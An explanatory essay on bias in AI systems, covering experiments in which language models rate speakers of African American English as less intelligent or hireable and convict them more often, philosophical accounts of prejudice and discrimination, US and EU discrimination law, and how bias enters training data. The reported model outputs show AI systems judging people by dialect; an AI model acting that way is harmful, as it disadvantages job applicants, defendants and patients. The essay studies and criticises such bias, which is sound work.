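Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They used tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which the translation changed to "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt about what a person who says this tends to be, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to various adjectives. For instance, if "lazy" had a probability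 of 2 per cent after the African American English version and 1 per cent after the standard one, the model associated the word with African American English.

The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but for speakers of the dialect they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models, the adjectives for dialect speakers were closest to the stereotypes Americans reported in a 1933 survey, and even more negative. A general penalty on dialects or errors does not explain the pattern, because texts in Appalachian English and texts with added noise did not produce it strongly enough.

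The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports the results of imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

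Training on human feedback improved only the direct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for African Americans was −0.2 in GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.0 in its successor, GPT-3.5. For dialect speakers it was −1.1 in GPT-3 and −1.0 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to mask their racism. But a model masks a view only if it holds the view and wants to hide it, and the experiment tested for neither. Their simpler account of the cause is that developers know about open racism and train against it, but nobody had taken steps against prejudice towards a dialect.

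Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap with another method. On a standard test with ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with other concepts. They gave the model a list of words and told it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

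bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype − 1.

If Julia gets six words about weddings and one about offices, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means complete association. GPT-4 scored 1 in an example where it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

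In a companion test, the model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Ben for management, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements like "women are bad at managing people". Both tests found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, though the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people.

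Results on the two tests were related. When a GPT-4 association score was one point higher, the odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high, which is the difference between a 50 per cent chance and a 73 per cent chance. But the researchers ran both tasks in a single prompt and had designed the decisions to match the word lists, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the association test would predict ordinary hiring decisions. The bias was also smaller when GPT-4 judged one person at a time.

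### Results from newer models

Experiments in 2026 found that the dialect gap persists in newer models, while word associations have become much weaker in some of them. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts in the two dialects and their writers. For texts in African American English, the models answered "yes" less often by 77 percentage points when asked whether the tone was professional, 31 points when asked whether the writer was hireable, and 18 points when asked whether the writer was intelligent. The result for tone is weak evidence of prejudice, since many employers consider the dialect unprofessional and a model could be applying their convention. That convention would not explain the lower ratings for intelligence, which 16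 of the 19 models gave.

Names produced a different pattern. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, whereas studies of human employers have found the reverse. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for the form of discrimination that auditors can most easily check. Eighteen models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. Only 116 of the 2,964 name comparisons were statistically significant, so much of the evidence for stereotyping by name comes from different models rating the same group higher. The models may agree because they learned from much the same text.

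Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets on 12 traits. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when a model saw the same tweet in both dialects together, as it might when ranking applicants, and was larger still when the prompt named the dialects. The effect of naming the dialects seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models respond favourably to open questions about race, but training that covers questions about African Americans may not cover dialect labels on tweets.

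Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test for 15 stereotypes. They compared answers with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
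| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large drops, Claude's is stronger evidence of reasoning's effect because it comes from one model with reasoning switched on and off, while the first row compares two different models. Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups. For example, the models still paired unpleasant words with words like "cause", which is neutral in itself but often appears near words for bad things. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from the training developers gave the models, which covered stereotypes but not words like "cause".

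Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and almost none on the association between skin tone and unpleasantness. This may be because "light" and "dark" have good and bad meanings unrelated to people. Similarly, GPT-4's pairing of "black" with unpleasant words may come partly from phrases like "a black mood".

### Whether new evidence would change a model

A model's weights usually stay fixed once people start using it. If a hiring program underrated a thousand speakers of a dialect who all proved to be excellent workers, it would underrate the next one in the same way. A printed encyclopedia cannot correct itself either, and nobody calls it prejudiced. The program's behavior resembles the resistance in Allport's test, but Allport was concerned with people who keep their views after being exposed to new knowledge, and the program never received the thousand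 work records.

Text in a prompt can change a model's answer without changing its weights. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests how a passage's dialect affects what a model predicts will follow. Standard English was more predictable to all six models, even after a passage in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9 per cent of the time, but Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63.4 per cent of the time, so models differ in how far they adapt. A preference for standard English may simply reflect how common it is in training text, and does not by itself imply a low opinion of people who speak differently.

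Retraining can change the weights. Suppose developers take the model that learned from a hundred examples to follow "the nurse said that" with "she" 80 per cent of the time, add a hundred new examples split evenly between "she" and "he", and train it again on all two hundred. The best-fitting probability of "she" falls to 65 per cent, which is what the combined evidence supports. A prejudiced person would have stayed near 80, so by Allport's test this model had only a prejudgment.

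In practice, retraining has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. This reduced the gap on some traits, including sophistication, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared them. The new data gave the model target scores but no facts about the speakers, so the experiment tested whether training could change its ratings, not whether evidence could. Training on human feedback also failed to remove the dialect gap in GPT-3.5, but that does not show resistance to evidence if the training included nothing about dialect.

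A model acquires its associations through training, so if that training counts as learning a stereotype, further training on better data should count as unlearning it. Someone might object that retraining is done to a model from outside, as surgery might remove a belief from a person, and so cannot show that the model is open to evidence. But the original training was too, and if neither counts as learning, the model never held a belief that could resist evidence.

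Culpable resistance is easier to find among a model's developers. Developers who learn that their model underrates speakers of a dialect and keep selling it unchanged have ignored evidence they could have acted on. Bersini's point about responsibility fits them well, but it is less convincing for developers who tested carefully and had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Dispositions and attitudes

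The dialect experiments show that many models are disposed to rate a speaker lower when the dialect changes but the meaning does not. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions might conclude that these models believe the stereotype. But GPT-4 was also disposed to reject stereotypes when researchers stated them openly. Ms. O had the same conflict, since she sincerely professed equality but still marked Mary down. One could say that she believes in equality and has a bad habit, that she believes the stereotype and deceives herself, or that she has no settled belief. Models are harder still to interpret, because switching on reasoning removed most of the measured association in Claude Opus 4.1, and neither setting is better evidence of what the model really believes.

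Indirect tests do not settle the question even for people. Apsel and Jones describe a long dispute over whether the Implicit Association Test reveals hidden personal attitudes or only associations that people absorb from their surroundings. If a high score doesn't show that a person is hostile to a group, a similar score cannot show that a model is. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing human and machine scores directly, and note that measuring something indirectly does not show whether it is conscious.

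If a model underrates a job applicant because of her dialect, she can complain without first settling whether a model can be prejudiced. Begby argues that people who act on a justified but false prejudice may be blameless and still owe compensation, because whether they wronged someone depends on that person's rights, not on what they could have known. By the same reasoning, an employer who trusted the model in good faith might still owe the applicant a new review of her application.

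## Discrimination with and without intent

An employer whose model underrates speakers of a dialect may have wanted that result, known about it and accepted it, or never known about it. People who call all three cases discrimination often don't distinguish between acting on purpose, acting from ill will, and leaving one group worse off.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a council had discriminated against Mr James because of his sex, even though it only wanted to help people on low incomes. The council let pensioners use its swimming pool for free. State pensions then began at 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming at the age of 61, she got in free and he paid 75 pence.

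Someone can also act out of ill will without producing an unequal result. For example, a manager who despises a group might reject everyone from a certain school because he wrongly believes that most of its pupils belong to that group. Conversely, MatGPT rejected Mary although nobody had set out to exclude women.

### Four cases

Suppose a lender wants to turn away group B but knows that asking about group membership is illegal. It looks for a permitted question that separates B from group A, and finds that 80 of its 100 applicants from B live north of the railway line, compared with 10 of its 100 from A. It then refuses everyone who lives there. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) calls this masking. A lender could also mask its aim by choosing skewed training data, such as records from a year when B's borrowers did unusually badly.

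Masking is older than AI. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) describes redlining, in which US organisations with racist aims drew neighbourhood boundaries to influence who could get a mortgage. Masking doesn't require ill will, however. The lender may have nothing against B but believe that its richest customers do.

A developer can also favour a group for benign reasons. Suppose she adds five points to every woman's score in a hiring model because the industry shut women out for decades. A man with 72 points then loses a job to a woman who scored 70 before the bonus. The developer wishes him no harm, but he loses the job because of his sex, and she intended the scores to favour women.

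In the next case, a company tests its model before release and finds that the model rates speakers of African American English lower than other people who say the same thing. Fixing this would take three months, so the company sells the model as it is. The company did not choose this bias and would prefer a model without it.

Finally, suppose a program that reads CVs makes mistakes with one rare page layout. Years later, somebody discovers that only one college taught this layout and that nearly all its students came from one ethnic minority. The developer had tested the program on every group it had data about, and no record linked the layout to the minority. The developer therefore could not have known about the skew.

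### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. It covers the masking lender, if someone can prove the lender's intent, and it can also cover the well-meaning developer. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred women from jobs involving lead unless they could show they were infertile. The company wanted to protect unborn children, but the Supreme Court held that a kind motive did not make the policy neutral. That same year, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex, which would rule out the five extra points if a court treated the model as a test. Older Supreme Court decisions do allow voluntary affirmative action plans in limited circumstances, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes.

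Disparate impact concerns results. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina plant. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed this, the company began requiring new hires in the better departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

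The lower courts had found no racial purpose behind the new requirements. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the part of the Act on employment, also forbids practices that look fair but in effect exclude a group, unless the employer can show that they relate to the job. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has up to three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

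Kassam and Marino give the example of a strength test that more men than women pass. A fire service could defend the test because firefighters need upper-body strength, but a school hiring teachers could not. Regulators have used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to decide which disparities deserve a closer look. If an employer accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the ratio of group B's acceptance rate to group A's is 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, though it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

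The Constitution, which governs what public bodies do, sets a different test from Title VII and *Griggs*. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed a test of verbal skills about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that an unequal result alone does not violate the guarantee of equal protection, and that the applicants had to show a discriminatory purpose.

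In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court explained what makes a government's purpose discriminatory. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute priority for many public jobs, and more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score in one examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators plainly knew that their law disadvantaged women, but the Court ruled that this knowledge did not prove a discriminatory purpose. A government has such a purpose when it chooses a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court added that the law also disadvantaged a great many men who were not veterans, so it was hard to see as a pretext for favouring men.

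Under the *Feeney* test, the masking lender discriminates on purpose, but the company that sells a model with a known dialect skew does not, even if it is certain of the effect. If the railway line stopped dividing A from B, the lender would look for another question because it wanted to exclude B, whereas the company would carry on as before if the dialect skew vanished. If the company sold the model to employers, applicants harmed by the skew would have to rely on disparate impact, as would those with the unlucky CV layout.

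### Why learned models fit the law badly

Barocas and Selbst argue that neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact doctrine deals well with models that learn from data. Disparate treatment requires a person who meant to discriminate, and often there is none. Disparate impact does not require intent, but it excuses practices that predict success at work, and these models are built to predict it. Suppose supervisors rate workers from group B half a point lower than workers from group A for the same performance. A model trained on past ratings will predict next year's ratings accurately, partly because it gives group B the same half-point penalty. An employer could present this accuracy in court as evidence that the model is job-related.

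Their argument depends on how closely judges look at the label. A judge who asks whether the ratings measure good work, not only whether the model predicts them, would find the prejudice behind the half point. The last step of a disparate-impact case may also be easier with models than with older hiring practices. Two lending rules matched all ten of the invented bank's records. When several rules predict equally well, one may exclude fewer people from B. But a rejected applicant can seldom search for such a rule, because the employer or its supplier has the data.

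A company that tries to correct a disparity can face a claim of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. A developer who compares several designs before anyone applies is on safer legal ground than one who changes the scores of actual applicants, but the decision leaves the cases in between open to dispute.

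### The law in December 2026

President Donald Trump's order of 23 April 2025 set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability in the US as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), such liability violates the Constitution because it requires policies that rebalance outcomes along racial lines. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, reports that the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements.

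Agencies then rewrote their rules. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes an April 2026 rule in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that federal credit law does not recognise disparate impact. In July the Education Department decided that school policies that harm one group more than others count as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines a similar rule change by the Department of Health and Human Services. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, which it believes exceed its authority.

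For hiring, the main document is a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026. It declares that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) goes further and treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". On that reading, unequal results would matter only as evidence of hidden intent. An employer that used a model to hide deliberate discrimination, as the masking lender did, could still lose in court, but a company that knowingly sold a skewed model to employers would face little legal risk.

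The opinion's central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid them. Former EEOC leaders answered in July that the department had identified no evidence of this, and that Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, whatever the motive. They also call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. The department's argument is stronger when employers find it hard to justify a test. An employer that can easily prove its test measures ability to do the job has no reason to hire by race, but one that faces years of litigation over every disparity may use quotas to avoid it. That is a reason to simplify the proof, but not to accept any test that seems useful, which would allow most of the models that worried Barocas and Selbst.

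Neither the order nor the opinion repeals a statute. Husch Blackwell notes that the opinion does not bind federal courts and that workers can still sue under Title VII. Disparate impact also still applies under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A bank that unknowingly used the same skewed model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages, but the federal credit regulator would no longer recognise one over the car loans.

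*Mobley v. Workday* is the largest test of these rules for AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let disparate-impact claims continue. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a stand-in for disability.

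Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. That answers a charge of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, since Duke Power's tests did not look at race either. Workday also argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two November filings in which Workday opposes letting potentially millions of applicants sue together and asks the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. If so, the same feature could have an unequal effect at one employer and none at another. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class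 Action* (2026) reports that the class action hearing is due in March 2027.

Discrimination under European Union law does not require intent. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives use similar wording for sex, age, disability and religion. Even direct discrimination, the closest European equivalent of disparate treatment, does not require a hostile motive.

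The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in Bulgaria had mounted its meters under two metres high in most places, but six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to find direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise, they had to decide whether the high meters were necessary, and whether the offence and stigma they caused were out of proportion to the aim. A shopkeeper who was not Roma brought the case, and the Court held that the law protected her too, because the meters disadvantaged her along with her neighbours.

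### What makes discrimination wrong

A law against unintended discrimination makes sense only if such discrimination is wrong in some way. Richard Arneson, in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006), argues that discrimination is wrong in itself only when it comes from unwarranted animus or prejudice. This explains why people resent a bigot's refusal more than a clerical error that harms them just as much. It doesn't easily explain what is wrong with a lender who excludes someone only to please rich customers, because the lender has no animus of his own. Arneson can still condemn the exclusion for its consequences, but then the lender's motive is not what makes it wrong.

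Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) traces the wrong of discrimination to a failure of respect rather than to hostility. Respecting people means recognising that their interests count equally and that they run their own lives. Someone can fail to do this through indifference, without disliking anybody. A company that sells a model despite its poor performance on a dialect shows such indifference if it would have delayed the release for a fault that hurt speakers of standard English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson permits generalisations about groups if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart. A bank therefore fails to respect an applicant's autonomy if it has her long record of repayment but judges her mainly by her group.

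Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination wrongs people when it demeans them by treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans people depends on its meaning in a particular society. In a country with a history of segregation, a head teacher who seats pupils by race demeans them even if she only likes how it looks, whereas seating them by surname would not. So a practice can be demeaning without anyone intending it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely to return a result related to an arrest record than searches for white-sounding ones. On Hellman's account, such a pattern could be wrong even if nobody lost a job over it. Her critics can reply that people disagree about what a practice means, and that a low score inside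 a bank's computer may have no public meaning.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) argues that discrimination is wrong because it harms people, and gives more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. This account covers the widest range of AI cases, because losing a job does the same harm whatever the developer intended. But it seems to miss some wrongs. If a bigot rejects a woman who gets a better job the next day, he has left her no worse off, yet most people would say that he wronged her. The account also needs a baseline for measuring harm, because an applicant may do worse with the model than with a fair employer but better than with the prejudiced manager it replaced.

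Kassam and Marino also judge by effects, but look at society as a whole. They argue that an algorithm's use is racist if it reinforces the existing racial hierarchy, whatever its makers intended. Its use could still be racist even if its error rates were equal across groups. To tell whether it had discriminated, a developer would have to know how customers use the model and what happens to people afterwards.

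The four accounts of individual wrongs give these verdicts:

| Case | Bad motive | Disrespect | Demeaning meaning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender hides an exclusion | wrong if prejudice drives it | wrong | wrong if it marks the group as inferior | wrong if the group loses by it |
| Developer favours a group kindly | not wrong | wrong only if the others' interests count for less | rarely wrong, though it can patronise | depends on who gains and loses |
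| Company sells a model with a known skew | not wrong | wrong if it would have repaired the fault for others | depends on what the skew conveys | wrong if the harm outweighs the benefit |
| Developer could not have known | not wrong | not wrong | possibly wrong | possibly wrong, though nobody is to blame |

Much of the disagreement in the last row comes from using one word to judge both a person's conduct and a result. The bad-motive and disrespect accounts describe what is wrong with a person's conduct, while the other two can also describe what is wrong with a result. So Begby's point that blameless people can still owe compensation applies to the developer of the CV program too.

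### Negligence, recklessness and equal care

The law has long dealt with people who cause harm without wanting to. In the usual legal sense, a person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would notice. The company in the dialect case is at least reckless if it had no good reason to sell the model before fixing it. David Oppenheimer argued in *Negligent Discrimination* (1993) that US employers should also be liable when they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination they should have expected.

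Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined such discrimination to include unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. Legislators postponed the start date in 2025. A duty of this kind would apply to a company that knows of a skew but not to one that could not have known.

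Selling a model with a known skew can be justified. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of tumours in group A and 80 per cent in group B, while doctors working alone find 75 per cent in both. Delaying its release by three months would mean more deaths in both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test from Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. A hospital could start using the program at once, but the developer should also start working to narrow the gap.

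What a developer could have known about a model's bias depends on what others had already found. Before researchers published the dialect results in 2024, a company might reasonably have tested its model only with direct questions about race, but it has less excuse for doing so now. A careless audit can also miss a skew by combining results across jobs. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B for each of two jobs. It passes 60 from A and 30 from B for the first job, and 30 from A and 60 from B for the second. Its overall pass rate is 45 per cent for both groups, though it fails the four-fifths rule for each job. Workday's argument that customers configure its features also bears on who should do the checking. A vendor can compare results across many employers, but only the employer may know which cutoff it chose and why.

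A formula from the US judge Learned Hand gives a rough test of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, he wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose a dialect test costs $60,000, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a serious skew, and the skew would cost applicants $1 million. Since *P* × *L* is $100,000, the developer ought to run the test. But if it counts the losses of these applicants at half their value, *P* × *L* falls to $50,000, and skipping the test looks reasonable. It has reached the wrong decision without hostility and without getting a single probability wrong.

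Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King make this kind of discounting central to fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about the groups that an algorithm scores. A lender's care shows in how it weighs mistakes. If it gives a weight of *R* to refusing someone who would have repaid, and a weight of *D* to lending to someone who defaults, it should lend when the probability of repayment is above *D*/(*D* + *R*). Suppose *D* is 3 for both groups. A lender that sets *R* at 2 for group A will lend above a probability of 0.6. If it sets *R* at only 1 for group B, the threshold for B is 0.75. An applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying would then get a loan only if she belonged to group A.

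Treating groups with equal care can also require different thresholds. Robert Long, whom the encyclopedia also cites, argues that fairness requires them when the harm from errors really differs between groups. If people in B have smaller savings, so that a refused loan hurts them more and *R* is 3, their threshold should be 0.5. In the United States, a lender that set thresholds by race for this reason would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

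Outsiders rarely see how a lender weighs its mistakes, but they can count them. Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Hellman objects that the ratio also depends on base rates. To see why, suppose a lender uses a threshold of 0.6 for everyone, and its scores match the true chances of repayment:

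| | Applicants scored 0.8 | Applicants scored 0.5 | Refused but would have repaid | Accepted but default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 40 | 4 |

The lender wrongly refuses ten people in B for each bad loan it makes there, while in A it makes more bad loans than wrongful refusals. Yet it weighs the two mistakes the same way for both groups. Hellman therefore treats a difference in the ratio of wrongful refusals to bad loans as a sign that something may be unfair, and the difference still needs an explanation.

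The bank may have given 80 people in B a score of 0.5 because it has too little information to tell the good risks among them from the bad. If it paid for detailed records on A but settled for sparse ones on B, it cared less about B before it scored anyone, and using the same threshold for both groups does not make up for that.

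## How prejudice gets into training data

A bank that buys detailed records on one group and sparse records on another has shaped its model's errors before training begins. Anyone who builds a dataset makes many such choices, including what to predict, whose records to collect, who labels them and what to throw away. Sometimes a person's prejudice enters the data at one of these steps. In other cases, the data disfavour a group even though nobody involved thought badly of its members.

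### Choosing what to predict

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used version of this software, using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital automatically put forward for its programme the patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3 per cent.

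The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the programme's cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate predictions of cost would inevitably understate how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

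The researchers then trained three models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. The manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as white patients fell by 84 per cent.

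The manufacturer had innocent reasons to predict cost, since insurers record it precisely and the programme partly aimed to save money. But prejudice may already have affected the care that patients were billed for. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on how doctors perceive Black patients, and a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when the doctor was Black. Poverty also keeps people from seeing a doctor, even when they have insurance, so cost would understate the needs of any group with poor access to care, even if its doctors were not prejudiced. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the fault as a mismatch between the target, health needs, and its proxy, cost, rather than as model bias in the conventional sense.

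A hospital that has no label except cost can still reduce the damage by removing some features from its model. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost from a synthetic version of the same records. One used 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic data were removed. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

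### Copying past decisions

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that a staff member had written to imitate its selection panel. The program's gradings matched the panel's at least 90 per cent of the time. It marked down women and people with names that did not look European, and an official inquiry found in 1988 that it may have denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year. The prejudice came from the panel's decisions, which the staff member had copied faithfully.

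Amazon's abandoned hiring tool may have reproduced prejudice, but it is hard to say whose. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

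Amazon removed the effect of the particular terms it had found, but could not rule out that the models would use others. The tool also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, who said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. Amazon said recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

Prejudiced recruiters could have produced this result by rejecting qualified women. So could a shortage of female applicants, if the models scored people by how closely they resembled past applicants, as MatGPT did. Dastin's report does not describe the labels in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

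Records of human decisions may now also contain the biases of AI systems. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time. An employer that trained a new model on those choices would copy the earlier AI's bias into it, even though people had made every decision.

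### Uneven detection

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and 10 per cent of each group commits an offence. The police detect 60 per cent of the offenders in group A and 30 per cent in group B. The records then contain 60 offenders from A and 30 from B, so A appears to offend at a rate of 6 per cent and B at 3 per cent. In general,

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate.

More records will not correct the error. A recorded rate of 6 per cent could come from a true rate of 10 per cent with 60 per cent detection, or from a true rate of 20 per cent with 30 per cent detection. The arrest records are the same in both cases. Even a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate A as twice as dangerous as B.

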